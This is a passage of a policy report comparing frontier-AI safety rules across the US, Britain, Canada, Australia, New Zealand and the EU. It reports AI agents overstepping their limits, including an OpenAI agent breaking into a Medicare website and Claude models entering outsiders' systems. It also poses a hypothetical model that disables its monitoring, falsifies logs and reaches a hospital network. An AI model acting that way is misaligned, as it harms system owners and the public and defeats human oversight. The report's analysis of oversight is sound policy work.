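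*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted, which are organised much like banks' risk controls. The accord came shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had accessed systems that were off limits. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems are fixed.

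The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
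| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also write the standards that the auditors will check them against, so a company with undemanding standards could pass easily. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

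Supporters see an advantage in moving quickly without a statute. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg called it "a start". The commitment got six competitors to accept outside auditors within three months, which Congress has not done.

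### Breaking a voluntary commitment

If one of the six companies has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day, the accord imposes no penalty, and no regulator can order the company to comply. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Without a new law, such a board could do little more than criticise.

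The administration could still harm the company, for example by giving government contracts to its rivals. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department gives every developer a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. But this pressure depends on which companies officials favour, and an official may overlook a broken promise by a friendly company while punishing a minor lapse by an unfriendly one.

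The Federal Trade Commission can also use consumer law against companies that deceive their customers, as it has often done over broken privacy promises. It could try the same if a company falsely claimed that an auditor had approved a model. It would have more trouble with the promise about board meetings, because the companies only "will aim to" hold them, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

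California law can make a developer's voluntary commitments binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek a fine if they fail to follow it. If a company includes its auditing commitment to the president in that framework, breaking the commitment may violate state law. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer to leave the commitment out of the framework.

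### Three state laws

The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California came first, and the other two states adopted much of its approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the figures for New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
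|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Reporting duty similar to the other two |
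| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In California, a framework has to explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company, rather than the state, decides how safe its models have to be. It publishes that standard, and the state can punish it for ignoring it.

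This design suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can write rules. It also encourages companies to make few and vague promises, because those are harder to break. The Illinois audits should help somewhat, since an outsider will examine what the company did. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the earlier two.

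The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. It would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and what prosecutors might find in its files.

A state's AI law can apply to developers based elsewhere. A developer based in Texas, for example, would have to obey New York's law if it offered its models there, and few companies would give up New York's banks as customers to avoid writing a safety framework. So in practice, three states can set disclosure rules for much of the world's frontier AI.

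### A serious incident, hour by hour

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has several billion dollars in revenue and customers in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that a model, outside of any test, has switched off the software that monitors it and falsified the logs to hide the change. They conclude that the model is materially more likely to cause a catastrophe than they had thought.

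Under California's law, a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring counts as a "critical safety incident" if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, 15 days after discovering it. If the incident also meets New York's definition, the company must report it to an office in that state's Department of Financial Services by about 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The company must also check its reporting duty in Illinois, though no compulsory audit will take place there until 2028.

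On Wednesday afternoon the engineers find that the model has also got into a hospital's network and could interfere with the ventilators. Because this is an imminent danger to life, the company now has 24 hours under California's SB 53 to warn a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 does not require it to warn the hospital, although another law might, and a sensible company would do so even if no law required it.

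No frontier-AI law requires the company to notify CAISI, the NSA or any other part of the federal government. If the company has signed the accord, its internal safety team should report to the board committee. The public may hear nothing for a long time, because California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised annual summaries.

If the company's engineers decide on Monday morning that the deception does not materially raise the risk, California's 15-day reporting period never begins. Many real incidents also fall outside the definition. Mascellino notes that by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outsiders' systems without permission. Such an intrusion is reportable in California only if something more happens, such as someone being injured or the model deceiving its developer in a way that reveals a greater catastrophic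 risk. A law meant to give early warning would ideally also collect reports of near misses, as aviation regulators do.

### The fight over pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. This is called pre-emption. Supporters want it for AI because developers would otherwise have to follow as many as 50 sets of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, as supporting clear and uniform federal standards instead of a patchwork.

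Trump has pushed in the same direction without Congress. He signed an order on pre-empting state AI laws in December 2025, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, Pillsbury (2026) reports. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to block such laws.

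The opposition comes from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the main draft bill within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak for frontier safety so far. The three laws are similar enough that one carefully written framework could meet most of their requirements, and a company that reports within 72 hours easily meets California's ordinary deadline. The complaint would be stronger if more states passed laws with conflicting definitions. Congress has also learned from state laws. According to IAPP, the House draft adopted and expanded Illinois's idea of independent audits, which would not have been possible if Congress had already stopped states from legislating.

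A better argument for a national law is that a federal regulator could run classified tests and learn from intelligence agencies how a foreign army might use a model. A state such as Illinois has no intelligence service and cannot run those tests. Pre-empting state rules would then be reasonable, provided that Congress replaced them with something at least as strong.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

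Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a version of that exchange on 4 June. Their 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a framework, issue a safety report before each new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law. IAPP reports that audits would have been held twice a year and that auditors would have had protection from some lawsuits.

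In July the two sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would go further than the state laws by having federally licensed auditors judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, not only whether the companies follow them. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it leaves technical standards out of the statute and so can adapt as models change. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying a suspension order would carry maximum penalties of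 $10 million and ten years in prison, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

Sources disagree about which companies the bill covers. PolicyRisk gives revenue thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion, whereas Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says coverage depends on spending on AI research and development. The sponsors' description is more reliable. A spending test would also make more sense, because a new laboratory can train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

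Licensing auditors matters because developers would otherwise choose who judges them. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes the government's power to revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proves poor. But it also wants officials to have milder powers, so that they can make a company fix a known weakness early. Officials whose only option is to suspend a model will often not act. The White House may object even to the present bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

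### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It too relies on outside evaluators and would pre-empt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But its evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, not get a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

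Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, an evaluator who finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. To stop the model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it on sale.

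Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argues that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

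Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

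Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June the government cut off two of its models without publishing any evidence, and a court applying the draft's test would have required some. The flaws that Fable 5 had found, which Anthropic described as minor, would hardly have shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Still, requiring a full hearing before any suspension would work poorly in a real emergency, when a few days may matter a great deal. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model for a short fixed period and require it to justify any extension in court. Congress would also have to decide how this power affects export controls, because officials who could not meet the standard for a safety order might otherwise send another export letter.

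### Use inside the company and harm abroad

A company can use a powerful model for months before anyone outside hears of it. The June executive order ties the government's early access to the model's release to partners, so government testers may never see a model that only the developer's staff use. The accord covers training as well as deployment, but it relies on the company to supervise itself.

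California does more, requiring a large developer's framework to deal with the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months, but it has to publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model to others. Neither California nor the federal government can forbid internal use of a model merely because its risk assessment looks alarming. Officials are therefore poorly placed to respond if a developer's most dangerous model is one it does not plan to sell.

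People in other countries have even less protection. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). California's SB 53 was already in force, but the breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident unless it injured someone or involved deception of OpenAI itself. Even if it had counted, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the California government, which would have had no duty under the law to inform the Australian government.

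## Rules for frontier developers in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no statute written for frontier developers. Their older laws on privacy, consumer protection and computer crime apply to OpenAI much as they apply to any other company. None of those laws requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework or report that a model has escaped its test environment. Britain and Australia have promised such rules. Australia's plans are more definite, largely because an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website in June 2026.

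### Britain's principles and its testing institute

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications. It asked each regulator to apply five principles in its own field, but Parliament never gave them legal force. *Governance of AI*, a report by a House of Commons committee, lists the principles as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

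This approach suits tools with a single purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, which the medicines regulator already knows how to assess. A frontier model has no equivalent regulator. The medicines regulator examines its use in diagnosis and the financial regulator its use in lending, but neither is responsible for checking whether the model itself can deceive its developer.

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. At a summit at Bletchley Park, also in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but some were slow to do so. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for this testing. The committee asked the next government to name any developer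 that had refused.

AISI's access has improved since then. For example, AISI helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's release in June 2026. But its access still depends on the developer's consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The last seems the most serious. If AISI judged a model unsafe and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it. AISI could publish its objections, but it might then lose access to the developer's next model.

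Engineers will probably tell more to researchers who cannot fine their employer, which is an advantage of voluntary testing. The committee credits AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talent, and wants to protect both. Parliament could keep this advantage by giving the power to compel and punish to a separate regulator that would use AISI's results.

Even if Britain had the power to demand access to models, an American order like the one of June 2026 could still cut AISI off along with other foreign users. Anthropic would then face conflicting orders from the British and American governments, and would probably obey the American one.

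Some older British laws do apply to foreign developers. Data protection law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in Britain, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers some chatbots. These laws deal with personal data and harmful content, so a developer could comply with both while selling a model that was very good at hacking into power stations.

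### The bill that Britain keeps postponing

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, but did not name a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Adding copyright made the bill harder to pass because it tied rules on dangerous models to a dispute between musicians and software companies.

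In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees pressed the government to act without further delay. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill covering the whole supply chain and a single regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said no country's current approach was "fit for purpose". *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations and that the government had two months to reply. One recommendation would give developers a duty of due diligence, so that responsibility would no longer fall only on the businesses that use their models. Another would ban software that infers people's emotions.

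The human rights committee was mainly concerned with harm to individuals, such as a discriminatory decision that nobody can explain. The business committee's November report is closer to the American debate about frontier models. It identifies ten gaps in British law. A developer does not have to provide evidence of safety before release, let anyone verify its claims, control how its own staff use an unreleased model, or report an accident. The government has no power to stop a model. The committee also found weak protection for whistleblowers and for people whom AI has harmed.

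The first gap the committee lists is that Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Until it does, a power to stop models would be hard to use fairly, because an official would have to decide case by case how much danger was too much. The committee thinks the government, answerable to Parliament, should define acceptable risk, not the developers. California, by contrast, lets each company set its own standard.

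The committee also recommends a general duty on developers to prevent harm. British workplace law has worked this way since 1974, when Parliament required employers to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, without listing every dangerous machine. Such a duty doesn't become outdated when the models change. However, developers would not know how to satisfy it, at least until regulators had issued guidance and courts had decided some cases.

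Most of the companies that Britain would want to regulate are foreign, but Parliament can set conditions for any company that sells to British customers, and inspectors could visit Google DeepMind's head office in London. The committee therefore overstates the problem when it describes the American and Chinese firms that make most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain still can't easily regulate a model in San Francisco that only its developer's staff use.

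In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described UK ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### The Manchester Compact

On 29 November AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. He read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It did not know whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns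 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
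- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but none of these measures requires developers to do anything.

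Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has put the international agreement ahead of a British AI law. There is a reasonable case for this order, since developers would rather follow one standard than twenty, and a country that regulates alone may lose investment to others. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include both the United States and China. Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". Hours earlier, at the same event, President Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence" (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

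The third guardrail is probably the easiest to agree on and would add the least, because six American companies have already promised Trump that they will hire outside auditors. Quick reporting of incidents to foreign governments would be a real gain, since neither the White House Accord nor any American state law provides for it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail's goal, if AISI is right about current safety methods.

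Britain would not have to wait for the G20 to pass a law on reporting. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would require organisations that run essential services, data centres and IT systems to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that built the agent would not. The bill does not yet cover government services, although an attack hit Britain's work and pensions department in November and Burnham suspects that the attackers used AI. The government has promised only to review whether to include those services.

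### Canada after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada came closer to passing a general AI law than the other three countries. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a plain description of each system. They would also have had to tell the minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

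The bill did not define "high-impact". The government planned to do that later by regulation, so Parliament was debating duties without knowing who would have them. ChatGPT was released five months after the bill was introduced. In November 2023 the minister proposed amendments that listed the kinds of system that would count as high-impact and added duties for general-purpose models, the class that includes frontier models.

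Critics objected that the government had consulted too few people, and that the industry minister would be responsible for both promoting AI companies and policing them. The proposed AI commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department. Placing AIDA in the same bill as a contested reform of privacy law slowed both. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, so AIDA and every other unfinished government bill lapsed without being voted down.

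Canada does not appear to have passed a general AI statute in place of the bill it introduced in 2022. Mark Carney's government appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May 2025, and Solomon soon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. American policy had also changed by then, and a strict Canadian law would have looked riskier than in 2022 to a government negotiating over tariffs with President Trump.

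Canada has had a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI since September 2023. Companies that sign it, such as Toronto's Cohere, promise to assess risks, test their systems and monitor them after release. The government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute mainly funds and carries out research, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

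Canadian privacy law applies to foreign companies with a real and substantial connection to the country. But the federal privacy commissioner cannot fine a company and has to go to court for a binding order. Quebec's privacy law is stronger, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it requires companies to tell people when a machine alone has made a decision about them. Like the British rules, it protects people's data but does little to limit what a model can do.

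### New Zealand's reliance on existing law

New Zealand never proposed a general AI law. Its AI strategy of July 2025, subtitled *Investing with Confidence*, is mainly about getting businesses to use AI. The government reasoned that a country of about five million people would gain more by adopting foreign models than by building its own, and that companies were holding back from using AI partly because they were unsure of the rules. It chose a "light-touch" approach that relies on existing privacy, consumer and human rights law.

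Relying on existing law is sensible for many everyday harms. If a bank in Auckland uses a model that discriminates against Māori customers, human rights law already covers the bank, whatever software it uses. New Zealand has no frontier developer, so detailed rules on how to train a model would apply to nobody in the country.

The approach works less well when the problem is in the model itself. New Zealand has no safety institute and depends on tests by other governments or by the developers. Its Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in the country, but the maximum fine is NZ$10,000, roughly ten seconds of revenue for a developer that takes in US$20 billion a year.

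*How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, a guide from New Zealand's national cybersecurity agency (NCSC), advises organisations to protect themselves by fixing software flaws promptly, replacing old systems and planning for incidents. The advice is sound, but the guide contains no requirements or recommendations for the companies whose models make these precautions more urgent.

### Australia drops its guardrails, then plans a regulator

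In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required companies to manage risks, test and monitor their systems, keep records, allow human oversight and show that they complied. Husic also wanted to apply them to developers of general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee every risky use of such a model.

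Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws were inadequate. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. In its April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks.

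The government instead set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate new AI abilities, share information and support timely action (Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The institute became fully operational in early 2026. For a major AI accident, the plan relied on the general framework Australia uses for other crises (Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*).

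In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese began to change course, announcing new national standards and an Office of AI in his own department (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). He still did not want a single regulator. Earlier that month, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had said that "every relevant agency and regulator" would share the work. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, disagreed in *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on her website.

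On 10 November, four months after Chaney's article, Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. By then he knew about the Medicare breach.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute, then turned to a website that publishes Medicare statistics. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

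Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
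| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |

The delay had several causes, and a reporting law would have fixed only some of them. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A reporting deadline usually starts when the company discovers the incident, so only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

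OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Under either, the Australian government would have heard at least two weeks earlier. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay, when the email went unread for more than a day and then stayed within one agency while its staff investigated.

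The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate in its timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise something this new. Nobody was sure whether the breach was unusual, so officials were slow to consider its wider implications. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

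### What Australia can do about a company in California

Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI apologised. Publicising a breach takes a government little effort and can embarrass a company that wants to sell to other governments, but the government must first know what happened.

Australia's computer crime laws already cover attacks from abroad on Australian systems, but prosecution would be difficult because the offences generally require a person who meant to get in and knew that they had no permission. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and the agent chose the method. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Australia's privacy law allows very large fines, but it was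 also of little use because the agent seems to have taken no personal information.

The review suggested closing this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the harm. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said a company should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

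In a case like this one, a court would look at what OpenAI did before the agent started work. Giving an agent access to live websites without the usual safeguards looks careless. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen an agent do this to a government before. That defence will weaken with each incident, but a new offence could not apply to what happened in June.

Australia's planned regulator would act earlier, with new standards requiring frontier companies to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and quickly notify the government when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Companies that broke these rules or refused independent checks would face penalties, though the government has not said how large. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches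 health system* (2026) reports that legislation could begin in 2027.

According to ABC News, the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. This would cover OpenAI, but a foreign laboratory with no Australian customers could remain outside the rules even if its agent reached an Australian website and caused the same damage. To cover that case, Parliament would have to base the reporting duty on where the harm occurs.

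Even if Australia fined an American developer, it could be confident of collecting only from money and property within its reach, because American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties. Regulators have struggled to enforce their decisions against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered the company to delete Australians' images, but it gave up pursuing the company in 2024 without confirming that it had complied. Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and was still arguing in 2025 about whether British law applied. It is easier to enforce fines against the large AI developers because they want Australian customers and data centres.

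The review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. Offices and data centres would give the regulator premises to inspect and assets to seize. But a government that has worked hard to attract a data centre may be reluctant to punish its owner, which could give the company leverage over the government.

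### The four countries compared

| Country | Duties written for frontier developers | Testing of models | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None; a bill promised since 2024 | AISI, often before release, if the developer agrees | Privacy and online-safety fines based on worldwide turnover; Google DeepMind is in London |
| Canada | None; AIDA lapsed in January 2025 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, if the developer agrees | Privacy law applies, but only Quebec's allows large fines |
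| Australia | None yet; standards and a regulator planned | Australian AI Safety Institute; penalties planned for refusing checks | Computer crime law applies but generally needs intent; new rules would cover companies operating there |
| New Zealand | None; the 2025 strategy relies on existing law | No institute | Privacy law applies, with fines of up to NZ$10,000 |

Opponents of legislation in countries of this size argue that it would achieve little, because developers design their models for the American market. If a small country's rules cost more to follow than its customers are worth, a developer can leave or release new models there last. The country also benefits from other jurisdictions' laws without passing its own. New Zealanders, for example, can read the safety frameworks that California requires companies to publish.

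In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay for news, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that regulates American technology companies may therefore have to deal with the American government as well.

But companies do not always leave. Australia has banned children under 16 from holding accounts on popular social media platforms since December 2025, and the big platforms stayed because they had more to lose by leaving than by complying. The likely cost of each AI rule therefore matters more than the size of the country. A small market alone could not make a company change how it trains its models, because that would be expensive, but Australia could ask for a report the company has already written for California,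 which would cost almost nothing to send.

The reply to the opponents is that a country with no law has no say over what developers must do and no right to know when something goes wrong. The Medicare case supports the second point, since California's law gave Australia no right to be told of the breach. A small country loses less by relying on others for pre-release testing, as long as AISI or its American counterpart shares the results, because a model's ability to hack is the same in Sydney as in London.

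A duty to report incidents would need a threshold. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour by frontier companies' products. An agency in Wellington could not read reports of them all, and most would have nothing to do with New Zealand. A more practical rule would require a report whenever a model enters a system in the country without permission or harms someone there. If all four countries adopted the same form and deadline, a developer would have one procedure to follow for a combined population of about 140 million.

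## Rules for frontier developers in the European Union, Japan and South Korea

The European Union, Japan and South Korea have passed laws for AI developers, while Britain and Australia have only promised them. Only the EU's law has much force against a frontier developer. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, keep the model off the European market and fine its developer hundreds of millions of euros. South Korea's largest fine is about $20,000, and Japan's law has no fines.

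### How the EU's law covers foreign models

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*.

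A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines usually put the lower limit at 10^23 training operations, so the category includes models far below the frontier. AI Tech Connect lists four duties that have applied to all developers of these models since 2 August 2025: to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on sale by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

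The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are about as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

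The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
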